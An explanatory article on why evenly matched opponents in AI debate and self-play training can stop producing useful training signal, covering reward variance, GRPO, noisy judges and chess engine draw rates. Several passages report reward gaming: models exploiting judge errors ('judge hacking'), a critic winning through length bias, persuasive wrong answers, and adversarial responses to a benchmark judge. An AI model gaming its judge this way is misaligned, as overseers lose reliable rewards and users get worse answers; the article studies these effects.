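# When evenly matched adversaries stop producing signal in AI debate and self-play training

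## What are self-play and AI debate, and what does "signal" mean in them?

Self-play trains an AI system by having it compete against itself or its earlier versions. AI debate applies this idea to answering questions. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict is the reward used to train them. Researchers proposed debate for tasks whose results are hard for people to check, such as a very long proof or a large change to a computer program. In both methods the opponents are about equally strong, usually on purpose, so their contests may end in draws, an equal share of wins, or agreement. Such a result could mean that the players have found the right answer, but it could also mean that the contests no longer provide anything for the systems to learn from.

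### Self-play and reward

The usual example of self-play is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It started with only the rules of each game and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations and picks the moves for both sides, so the earliest games are close to random. Under the rules, a finished game scores +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The adjusted network plays the next games. In chess, AlphaZero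 overtook Stockfish, a champion conventional program, after four hours of training.

Chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Some debate experiments instead use rewards between 0 and 1, so that if one player receives r, the other receives 1 − r. These games are called constant-sum because the rewards always total 1. Subtracting one half from each reward makes the game zero-sum without changing how any two ways of playing compare.

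An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Two players can score evenly without being at an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players who always choose rock draw every round, but either could win every round by switching to paper. They reach an equilibrium only when both choose randomly among rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. More generally, if the rules treat both sides alike, a player facing an exact copy of itself will score evenly on average, however well or badly it plays.

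Reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind debate training, raises the probability of whatever scored above average and lowers the probability of whatever scored below. Suppose a language model makes four attempts at one question, and they score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5. Each success is 0.5 above it and each failure 0.5 below it. This difference is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward in the same situation

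The advantage sets the size and direction of the update. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) goes through the possible cases: a positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves the model alone. (AlphaZero learns less directly, by way of its search, but it too depends on some games ending better than others.)

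Training signal means differences in reward that depend on what the player did. If all four attempts at a question earn the same score, there are no differences. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that, in one widely used method, such a question adds nothing to the update. If the judge picks winners at random, rewards differ, but the differences don't depend on what the player did, and the updates cancel over many games.

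### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game on which most later work builds. It has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
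5. The reward is zero-sum, so training pushes each debater to maximise its own chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument to a point small enough for the judge to settle, without listing every consideration about beaches and weather. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses.

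Debate is closely analogous to self-play in board games. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but can watch a second copy of AlphaZero answer it, follow the game to the end, and count the score. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. This difference matters a great deal because the rules of Go, unlike a human judge, always determine the winner correctly.

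A model trained through debate doesn't have to debate when it is used. Irving and colleagues say it can stop once it has given its answer, because the debate exists to produce a reward for training. During training, a debater that opens with a weak answer tends to lose when its opponent exposes the weakness, and the updates then make such openings rarer. The trained model's parameters already reflect that change, though the model could still debate itself to strengthen an answer. A debate run should therefore be judged by the quality of the opening answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, accordingly measures how accurate the answering model has become, which need not track how often the judge is right.

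The debaters also choose what they argue for, so neither has to defend a falsehood and both may argue for the same answer. Many experiments instead use assigned sides, where the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend. Irving and colleagues did this in their first test, a game about recognising handwritten digits, in which they made one player honest and the other a liar. Assigned sides guarantee a disagreement, but they also remove the choice of answer, which debate training is supposed to improve.

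### Why the debaters should be equally strong

The judge is weaker than the debaters, so it relies on each of them to expose the other's errors. But if one debater, Alice, is much stronger than the other, Bob, she could tell lies that he cannot refute, and the judge would reward her for them.

Self-play automatically makes the opponents evenly matched. If the same parameters play both Alice and Bob, each has the other's knowledge and skill. This also keeps the difficulty about right, since an untrained debater only has to beat an untrained opponent, and the opponent improves as the debater does.

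Shared parameters cannot equalise the two players' positions in the game. The second speaker may benefit from having the last word, or the first from setting the terms. Irving and colleagues expected any such bias to be measurable. Their remedies included having both debaters speak at the same time and playing each question twice with the order reversed.

### Two forms of debate, and what researchers compare them with

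The vacation example is a two-answer debate, in which each debater gives its own answer and the judge picks the better one. In a proposer-critic debate, the proposer gives the only answer, the critic attacks it, and the judge accepts or rejects it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second form with software. One debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value, the first debater traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library is in use. A human can check that without understanding the rest of the code. In the paper's formal version, the two sides receive opposite payoffs, and a set of debate rules succeeds if, at every equilibrium, the answering side is correct on almost all questions.

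Studies reward the critic in different ways. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a single Google model in both roles on mathematics problems and sampled the judge's verdict eight times per debate. If six of the eight votes went to the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore earned more whenever the judge doubted the answer, even when the answer was right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let the critic agree or disagree with the proposer, and both could win or both could lose, so the game was not zero-sum. The study used this setup to measure how accurately a judge labels answers and did not train the debaters.

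Equally able opponents can still have an uneven contest, and the proposer-critic form shows this most plainly. Kenton and colleagues used the same parameters for proposer and critic throughout, but found in preliminary runs that a critic free to write at any length soon won on almost all prompts because the judge was biased towards long text.

The natural baseline for testing whether the opponent in debate helps is training without one. One model answers, the judge scores the answer, and the score is the reward. When the judge is itself an AI model, this is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its known weakness is judge hacking, in which the model scores well by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. The signal can then be strong but misleading, because the rewards vary with what the model does but following them makes the answers worse.

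Training on ground truth is at the other end. A program compares the final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Kenton and colleagues treat the result as an approximate upper limit for any method that depends on a judge. This training is possible only for problems with an answer key, which don't need debate. Researchers use such problems for testing because they can hide the key from the judge during training and then use it to check whether the answers improved.

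### Four things that go by the name of convergence

People say that a self-play run has "converged" when any of four things happens. Each can happen without the others.

Draws depend on the rules of the game. When Silver and colleagues matched the finished AlphaZero against Stockfish over 100 games of chess, 72 were draws and AlphaZero won the other 28, so the wins were not evenly split. Rewards also still differed between games. If the 100 games are treated as attempts at one task, with a win scored as 1 and a draw as 0, AlphaZero's average score is 0.28, which puts a win 0.72 above average and a draw 0.28 below. Agreement does not apply to chess, because the players do not submit answers.

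An even split means that each side wins about half of the decided games. If two debaters always give different answers and the judge must always name a winner, each debater can win half the time without any draws or agreement. When a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, every reward is then 0.5 away from the average, which is the largest average distance that any win rate can give. The players may also be improving quickly, since the win rate stays flat if both improve at the same pace. Because the win rate between current players can hide this progress, Kenton and colleagues also set each player against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, where progress by one side changes the score.

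Agreement means that both debaters end up backing the same answer. Suppose Alice and Bob both say "Bali". The 2018 rules still require a winner, so the debate can't end in a draw. Wins need not be split evenly either, since the second speaker has the last word and might win 80 per cent of the time. Rewards still differ from one debate to the next, and the parameters keep changing. But because both debaters now back Bali, the rewards can teach them to argue better for it and contain no information about whether it was the right answer. Users will see only the opening answer, so they will never read the arguments that this training can improve.

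Finally, the updates can shrink to zero. If a critic wins every debate by a unanimous vote, every attempt by the proposer scores 0, so the average score and every advantage are also 0, and the proposer stops learning. The critic stops too, because all of its attempts score 1. This can happen without any drawn games, an even split of wins, or agreement between the two sides. The long-winded critic in Kenton and colleagues' early runs came close to this.

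Matching the debaters makes even or unanimous results likely, whether or not the answer is correct. Copies of one model tend to split their wins when the roles are fair, and they often know the same things, so they often give the same answer. We therefore need to know what else must be true for such a result to be evidence of a right answer, and how to recognise when the players have merely stopped producing differences that training could use.

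## When does an even contest leave a learner nothing to learn from?

The training signal weakens when most games are draws, when one side wins nearly every game, or when the verdict depends little on what the players did. Equal strength alone does not remove it. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the standard measure of how much rewards differ.

### Wins, losses and draws

Take a game without draws, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let p be a player's chance of winning. The average reward is then p. A win lies 1 − p above the average and a loss lies p below it, so

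variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If p is a player's chance of winning, p(1 − p) is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. It reaches zero only when the player always wins or always loses. Researchers who train language models on questions with known answers use the same expression, with p as the chance of a correct answer. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) calls it the question's "learnability".

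Draws change the result. Suppose two even players draw a fraction d of their games and split the rest, with a reward of 0.5 for a draw. The average reward is 0.5. A draw falls exactly on the average and adds nothing to the variance, while each decided game lies 0.5 away and adds 0.25. Therefore

variance = (1 − d)/4

With no draws this is 0.25 again. If 98% of games are draws, it is 0.005.

An example shows how much this slows learning. Suppose a certain move wins 60% of decided games, where ordinary play wins 50%, and has no effect on how often games are drawn. Its average reward is 0.6(1 − d) + 0.5d, which is 0.1(1 − d) above one half. To detect this edge, the learner must average over enough games for it to stand out from luck. The number of games needed is proportional to the variance divided by the squared edge. Turned upside down, that ratio measures the signal in each game:

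squared edge ÷ variance = 0.01(1 − d)² ÷ (1 − d)/4 = 0.04(1 − d)

The learner needs about 100 games if there are no draws, and about 5,000 if 98% are draws, for the edge to be twice the typical error of the average. (The move's effect on the variance is too small to matter here.) Both samples contain about 100 decided games, so the draws take time but add no information about this move. Playing the extra games may be practical for a board-game program that plays very fast, but may not be for a debate run that needs a judge to read every transcript.

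Draws are uninformative when nearly every attempt ends in one, whatever the player tried. But if a player in a bad position usually loses, a defence that secures a draw earns more than the average, and training will reinforce it.

### What happens to a group with equal rewards

Many current training runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It takes a group of attempts at each question, often 8 or 16, and divides each attempt's distance from the average by the group's spread:

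advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group spread

The spread is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Some versions don't divide by it. Either way, a group with equal rewards provides no learning signal.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the size of the update when rewards are 1 or 0. If k of G attempts succeed, the update points away from the failures and towards the successes, and GRPO multiplies that direction by √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.5 when four attempts succeed, 0.33 when one succeeds, and zero when none or all do. Without GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, each multiplier is squared, which further weakens the update from lopsided groups.

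The chance that a whole group scores the same is p^G + (1 − p)^G in a game without draws. With draws, the chance that every game in the group is drawn, d^G, is added. For eight attempts this gives:

| Contest | Chance that all 8 rewards are equal |
|---|---|
| No draws, each side wins half | 0.8% |
| No draws, one side wins 95% | 66% |
| No draws, one side wins 99% | 92% |
| Even players, half the games drawn | 0.4% |
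| Even players, 90% drawn | 43% |
| Even players, 98% drawn | 85% |

A moderate draw rate does no harm by this measure, since a third possible score makes it less likely that all eight games end with the same score. The learner loses signal when nearly every game has the same result, equally so whether that result is a draw or a win for the same side.

Uniform groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that a small Llama model had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would carry no signal. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17%, but 11% of the problems were always solved or never solved, and no group size helps with those. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, found a similar pattern in the logs of a real GRPO run with eight attempts per question. Over the whole run, 59% of training steps produced groups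 with no variation, and the share rose from 54% early in training to 62% near the end.

Both results come from single models graded against an answer key, where questions become too easy as the model improves. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves too, as long as games still have winners and neither role dominates.

Dividing by the spread can make a nearly uniform group seem more informative than it is. Suppose a group has seven draws and one win. Division gives the win an advantage of about 2.65 and each draw about −0.38. A win among seven losses would give the same numbers. The division restores the size of the update, but one win in eight is still weak evidence that the winning attempt was better than the others.

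### Why the average self-play reward cannot show progress

*To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) gives a short proof that a model playing itself earns one half on average, however well it plays. Let J(a, b) be the credit a judge gives attempt a when it faces attempt b, and suppose the two credits always add to 1, so J(a, b) + J(b, a) = 1. If a and b are drawn independently from the same model, the pair (a, b) is as likely as the pair (b, a), so J(a, b) and J(b, a) have the same average. These averages add to 1, so each is one half.

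The judge's quality doesn't change the average either. If the judge favours the second speaker, the first speaker might average 0.2 and the second 0.8, but the average across both roles is still one half.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a win rate near 50% can wrongly suggest that a model is learning almost nothing. The researchers trained language models by self-play on Tic-Tac-Toe, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation game, then matched the model against its own version from 16 training steps earlier. It won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Yet self-play on the three games raised one model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%.

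In a separate run, the model trained only against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its benchmark gains were smaller and soon levelled off. Liu and colleagues concluded that it had learned to exploit that opponent. A rising win rate against a fixed opponent is therefore weak evidence of general progress.

A model can learn even when its average reward never changes, because training treats the two sides separately. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model on hundreds of variants of machine-written games, explains how. For each seat in turn, the update is based on how a change in the learner's play would alter its reward if the opponent's play stayed the same. A change that beats the current opponent raises that reward, even though the average returns to one half once both sides adopt it. An update based on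 the reward averaged over both seats could not improve the model's play, because that average is fixed.

### Separate baselines for each role

The advantage is measured against an average result, and using a single average for both roles can distort it. Suppose the second speaker wins 80% of debates. Against an overall average of 0.5, its wins count as +0.5 and its losses as −0.5, so training reinforces most of what it says merely because it spoke second, and discourages most of what the first speaker says. These effects cancel over a very large number of debates, but they add noise in any one batch.

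When each speaker's result is compared with the average for its own role, 0.8 for the second speaker and 0.2 for the first, a win gives the second speaker an advantage of only +0.2 but gives the first speaker +0.8. The average squared advantage falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The remaining advantage reflects how well each side did for its role.

SPIRAL does this with "role-conditioned advantage estimation". It keeps a running average reward for each role in each game, updates it after every game, and subtracts it from the reward. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, the model's written reasoning before each move gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests dropped from 44% to 40%. With the role averages, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. The games still had winners in both runs,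 so noise in the advantages can damage a model even when rewards vary.

A running average needs many games of the same kind, but Li and colleagues had so many game variants that most came up only a few times in a run. Their baseline therefore combined the current batch's results for the same game and seat with a prediction based on earlier results from the whole collection of games. Self-play with this baseline raised the model's average on 13 benchmarks from 62.5% to 64.9% and did better than SPIRAL's method on the same games. However, no baseline can create a difference between eight identical draws, and draws were rare in these games, so the result shows little about play that mostly ends in draws.

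### Rewards that vary without teaching the right thing

Training can lose its useful signal when rewards don't vary, vary at random, or vary with the wrong thing. Measuring the variance of rewards detects only the first problem.

A judge that tosses a coin would pass every test so far: the variance is 0.25, and 99.2% of groups of eight contain both wins and losses. The flaw appears only when the variance is split into its two parts:

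variance of reward = variance between attempts in their chance of winning + chance variation left once the attempt is fixed

The second part comes from the judge's inconsistency and chance variation in the opponent's replies. The learner can use only the first part to tell which attempts were better, and that part is zero for the coin-tossing judge.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied what happens between a perfect judge and a random one. Their analysis of GRPO uses a single number:

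J = share of correct answers that the judge accepts − share of wrong answers that it accepts

If J is positive, correct answers receive more reward on average and gradually displace wrong ones. If J is zero, the model drifts without direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers displace correct ones. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. J is the difference, 0.2, so training should still improve the answers, but more slowly than with an accurate judge. If the model then learns to write wrong answers so persuasively that the judge accepts 90% of them, J falls to −0.1 and further training makes the answers worse. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the grading of Python programs. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

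In Rad and colleagues' basic model, all wrong answers are equally likely to fool the judge. But a debating model may find one kind of wrong answer that fools the judge nearly every time, and training will favour it even while J, averaged over all wrong answers, is still positive. Rad and colleagues also note that the error rates may shift as the model and the judge's behaviour change together. A J that is positive at the start of a run may therefore not stay positive.

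*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems and found that random grading errors did much less harm than a misdirected reward. With an exact grader, accuracy reached 44.4%, compared with 18.3% for prompting alone. Reversing a random 10% of the verdicts caused no measurable loss, and two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain. With a grader that checked only the format of the answer, the figures were 30% and 16%. That grader's verdicts depended on what the model wrote, but they rewarded format rather than correctness.

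Each failure needs a different check. Uniform rewards are visible in the training logs, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends recording the share of uniform groups from the first step. An experimenter can detect a random judge by running it several times on the same transcript and seeing how often the verdict changes. A judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing will pass both checks, so detecting it requires some questions with known answers or a more reliable judge.

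### Filtering out uniform groups

The model learns nothing from uniform groups, so one option is to discard them. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this with "dynamic sampling". It keeps drawing questions and generating answers until it has a full batch of questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Without this filter, the number of useful questions in each batch shrinks as the model masters more of them, and the updates become noisier. When the developers added the filter after their other changes, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50.

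The filter avoids wasted updates, but the model still has to generate the attempts that the filter discards. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the expected number of attempts at one question needed to get at least one success and one failure. If p is the probability of success, this number is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 when p is 0.5 and about 20 when p is 0.95. The same formula applies to draws if a decided game counts as a success and a draw as a failure. At a 98% draw rate, it takes about 50 games on average to get one of each.

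Researchers disagree about how much filtering helps. *DAPO* reported that its model reached the same performance sooner with the filter, despite the extra sampling. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that filtering required more compute and held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75.

One problem with filtering is that it changes which questions the model practises. The model nearly always fails all eight attempts at a hard question, so the filter tends to remove it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this limits training to questions of medium difficulty, and gives hard questions more attempts instead.

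*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that the hard questions left after filtering mainly train the model to avoid mistakes it has seen, with little extra push towards the correct answer. A rare correct answer is almost always in a mixed group already, so filtering hardly changes its average advantage. Wrong answers are mostly in uniform groups, where their advantage is zero. Removing those groups therefore raises the average penalty on the remaining wrong answers, to about 3.3 times its previous size when the success rate is 5% and each question gets eight attempts.

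Filtering can also supply disagreements for a debate. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample several answers to a mathematics question and drop the question if all of them earn the same reward. In one version of the method, they then show the model its two most common answers and ask it to weigh both and answer again. Training on both rounds improved the model's accuracy, both when it answered alone and in later discussions among several copies.

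This is a cooperative exercise, though, and an answer key determines the rewards. The filter keeps a question when at least one answer is right and at least one is wrong. Eight different wrong answers would all earn the same reward, so the filter would drop the question even though the answers disagree.

In a judged debate, the filter could use only the judge's verdicts. It would drop questions the judge got wrong every time, which does no harm, but it would keep nearly every question on which the judge was guessing. Filtering therefore removes questions whose verdicts don't vary, but it can increase the share of questions whose verdicts vary at random.

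### Averaged and graded verdicts

Another way to deal with ties is to get more than a single win or loss from the judge, for example by averaging several verdicts, as Kenton and colleagues did. Suppose half of a debater's attempts have a 60% chance of convincing the judge and the other half have a 40% chance. With one vote per attempt, the variance is 0.25, of which 0.01 comes from the difference between the attempts and 0.24 from randomness in the votes. Averaging eight independent votes reduces the random part to 0.03 and the total to 0.04, so the share that comes from the difference between the attempts rises from 4% to 25%.

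This is why a larger variance is not always better. Graded scores between 0 and 1 never vary more than win-or-lose scores with the same average, but they contain less noise and fewer ties. *SCOPE* (2026) uses this standard limit on variance to choose tasks of suitable difficulty.

Averaging works less well when the judge is nearly certain. If one attempt convinces the judge 99% of the time and another 99.9%, both will usually receive eight votes out of eight. Arcadia Alignment anticipated this problem in its experiments and instead used the probability that the judge model assigned to each verdict, which gives a continuous score from a single reading. This method required a judge that answers without reasoning first, which the group acknowledged was unlike a realistic training run.

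Asking a judge for a numerical score can still produce ties, because AI judges tend to reuse a few numbers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt received identical scores. When the judge compared two responses directly, it almost always chose one, and its choices recovered information lost in the scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found that one judge's separate scores tied on half of all pairs, while its rankings tied on 2.7%. More detailed scoring can also reduce ties. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaced a plain points total with a statistically estimated score and reduced the share of tied pairs by 2% to 58%, depending on the model and the subject.

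Breaking a tie is useful only if the judge can see a real difference. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* found that scoring, ranking and direct comparison were all close to chance at distinguishing attempts of nearly equal quality. Forcing a winner in such cases adds random variation to a group that had none. GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the spread of the scores, which can make a tiny difference count as much as a large one.

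A finer reward also leaves the judge's consistent errors in place. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded each response by its average win rate against the others in its group, which took much more compute than scoring responses one at a time. A model trained with a judge that did not reason before deciding showed severe judge hacking. A model trained with a reasoning judge was rated highly by the stronger judge used as the standard, but it earned its high score on a public benchmark by writing adversarial responses.

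## What do draws between strong chess, checkers and Go programs mean?

A long run of draws leaves a learner without signal, but the draws may also be correct. Checkers ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so a program that improves until it draws every game against an equal opponent is reaching the right result just as its training signal runs out.

### Checkers, where a proof exists

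Every position in checkers or chess has a value, which is the result (a win for one side or a draw) if neither player makes a mistake from there on. Solving a game here means finding the value of the starting position and a strategy that secures it.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that checkers is a draw if both players play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so the team worked from both ends of the game. Working backward from the end, they calculated the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. If only one piece is left, its owner has won. Every line of play from a two-piece position either leads to a one-piece position or ends in a draw by repetition, so the two-piece values follow from the one-piece values. The three-piece values follow from those, and so on up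 to ten.

Other programs searched forward from the start of the game until the lines that mattered reached this database. They could skip most positions because a proof that checkers is a draw has only two parts:

- Black, who moves first, can avoid losing. One good opening move is enough to show this, provided that it holds against every reply. The team chose the move from square 9 to square 13 and showed that all seven possible replies leave Black with at least a draw.
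- Black cannot force a win. Here White needs only one adequate reply to each of Black's opening moves, and the search found one for each.

The proof that checkers is a draw needed 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings. It provides a strategy that never loses, with either colour, against any opponent. Grandmasters had expected a draw for decades.

Self-play that converges to draws in checkers has therefore converged to the true value of the game. We know this from the proof, which covers every reply an opponent could make, whereas drawn games cover only the replies the two players chose. Two programs can also draw a position that one of them should win. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a ten-piece position in which demonstrating the win takes 279 moves, counting both sides. Their playing program, Chinook, usually searched 17 to 23 moves ahead. Two copies of a program with that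 range and no database could easily miss the win and draw.

Even a correct draw is weak evidence of how well a program would play after an opponent's mistake. Similarly, the checkers proof's stored solution may not contain the winning continuation after a blunder, because proving the draw did not require it.

### Chess, where draws increase with thinking time

Nobody has solved chess, which has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions. The best evidence about its value comes from games between very strong programs.

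Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants to study how rule changes would affect the game. Each program then played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. To keep AlphaZero from playing nearly the same game every time, the researchers picked each side's first ten moves partly at random, favouring the moves that the search had explored most.

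In ordinary chess, 88.2% of the one-second games and 97.9% of the one-minute games were draws. White won 18 of the 1,000 one-minute games and Black won 3. The draw rate also rose with thinking time in all nine variants. The table shows four of them, with a draw counted as half a win in White's score.

| Rules | Draws at 1 second | Draws at 1 minute | White's score at 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns may also move back | 91.6% | 99.0% | 50.1% |
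| Ordinary chess | 88.2% | 97.9% | 50.8% |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 86.1% | 97.1% | 51.1% |
| No castling | 84.4% | 96.8% | 51.3% |
| Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 71.9% | 89.4% | 54.0% |

This pattern is evidence that chess is a draw. If White could force a win from the starting position, stronger players should find that win more often, and White's score should climb towards 100%. Instead it fell from 51.8% to 50.8% when AlphaZero had more time.

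More thinking time does not produce draws in every position, which makes the evidence stronger. In the variant that lets pawns move sideways, White won 720 of 1,000 games from an opening called the Chigorin Defence at one second per move, drew 273 and lost 7. In a smaller set of games at one minute per move, White won every game. The extra time removed the draws, presumably because the position is a win for White.

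The evidence is still not proof. The winning line, if there is one, may be too long for AlphaZero to find even in a minute. The same network also plays both sides, so if it underrates a winning plan, White will not play it and Black will never have to defend against it.

Strong programs have misjudged positions before. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, recalls that engines of the 1990s rated the endgame of the Berlin Defence as about one pawn better for White. He trusted his own judgement and used the opening successfully as Black in his 2000 title match against Garry Kasparov. Modern engines rate most of the resulting positions as level. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same experiments, says only that the rising draw rate suggests that the variants are draws, as most experts believe ordinary chess to be.

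The draw rate also depends on who is playing. AlphaZero drew 96.8% of its one-minute games without castling, but humans drew 11% of their games in their first tournament under that rule, which used fast time limits.

A draw also does not show that the players are equally good. Stockfish drew most of the games in its first match with AlphaZero and won none. It managed those draws even though critics objected, as chess24 reported, that it had too little memory and could not manage its own thinking time. A chess player can make small errors and still draw, so a small difference in skill often does not affect the result.

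AlphaZero learned chess despite this, partly because its training games varied more than its best play. Tomašev and colleagues added noise to the search and chose the first 30 moves of each training game (counting both sides) partly at random. White scored 54.1% in self-play at the end of training, so White's wins exceeded Black's by 8.2% of all games. At least 8.2% of the games therefore had a winner, compared with 2.1% of the one-minute games.

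### How chess developers compare programs that nearly always draw

Developers of chess programs cannot rely on ordinary games to determine which of two strong versions is better. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) gives an estimated draw rate of 98.7% for a Stockfish build of 1 September 2026 in middlegame positions that the program scores as level.

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known contest between engines, faced the same problem. According to TCEC, closely matched engines draw nearly 90% of their games at long time limits if the openings favour neither side. Its organisers worried that a 100-game final might end with 95 draws, three wins for one engine and two for the other. One side must win at least three of five decisive games, even if each is a coin toss, so that result would be almost no evidence of which engine was better.

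To reduce draws, chess engine tournaments start games from openings that favour one colour. Engines measure advantage in pawns, and traditional engines usually rate the normal starting position at 0.15 to 0.20 in White's favour. In TCEC's top league, the chosen openings are typically worth 0.50 to 0.80 to one side, and some in the final exceed 1.00. The engines play each opening twice in a row with colours reversed, so each gets the better side once.

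Suppose engine A is slightly stronger than engine B. The pair of games might go as follows:

| Opening | A plays White | B plays White | A's points out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Draw | Draw | 1 |
| White is much better | A wins | Draw | 1.5 |
| White is winning | A wins | B wins | 1 |

The difference in strength shows only in the middle row, where White's advantage is close to the border between a draw and a win. A is good enough to win with White and to draw when B has White. Neither game alone would establish that A is stronger, because A's win might be due to the opening and its draw looks like any other draw.

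Stockfish's developers use the same method to test proposed changes to the program. Pohl announced in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* that they had adopted his collection of unbalanced openings and expected it to lower the draw rate from around 90% to around 50%. They also analyse results by pairs of games. *Fishtest Mathematics*, the documentation for Stockfish's testing system, lists five possible outcomes for a pair, from two losses to two wins. Two draws count the same as one win for each engine, since both leave the engines level. According to the documentation, this model needs substantially fewer testing resources than counting single games as wins, draws and losses.

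In 2025, Next Chess Move matched a new version of Stockfish against the much older Stockfish 15. The new version won 196 games, lost 42 and drew 250. The engines played each opening twice, swapping sides, and the new version won 156 of these pairs, lost 4 and tied 84. These figures imply that it offset 38 of its 42 losses by winning the same opening from the other side, so the opening probably caused most of those losses.

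Pairing also makes the measurement more precise. If the games in this test had been independent, the total score from two games would have had a variance of about 0.19. The variance of the pair totals was about 0.07, because much of the opening's effect cancels within a pair. Pairing therefore gives the same precision with a little more than a third as many games. The Stockfish project now also reports progress in pairs. Stockfish 17.1 won nearly twice as many pairs as it lost against its predecessor.

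The method fails if the openings are too one-sided, as in the last row of the example. Pohl advises keeping the draw rate at or above 45%, because below that too many pairs end with one win each. This happened in the 2026 TCEC final, where Chessdom's results show that Stockfish and a newer engine, Reckless, each won with White in the Robatsch Defence. The final's overall draw rate was below Pohl's limit, although his advice was about his own collection of openings.

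Draws in TCEC finals have become much less common. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the results of every final Stockfish has won. In each of its two 2019 victories, 81 of the 100 games were draws. The 2025 final had 43 draws and the 2026 final had 36, with Stockfish winning 41 games and losing 23 in 2026. The engines improved over this period, so stronger play cannot explain the decline. The draw rate probably fell because the openings became more unbalanced, though different opponents may also have contributed. The draw rate in these finals is therefore poor evidence about the value of the normal starting position.

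Changing the openings can also change what the test measures. A Stockfish maintainer, quoted in the forum thread *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening*, was happy with the unbalanced openings overall but described a case where the measured difference between two versions depended considerably on the set of openings. An engine may have a larger advantage over its opponent when defending difficult positions than in the positions it would normally choose.

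### Go, where the rules remove most draws

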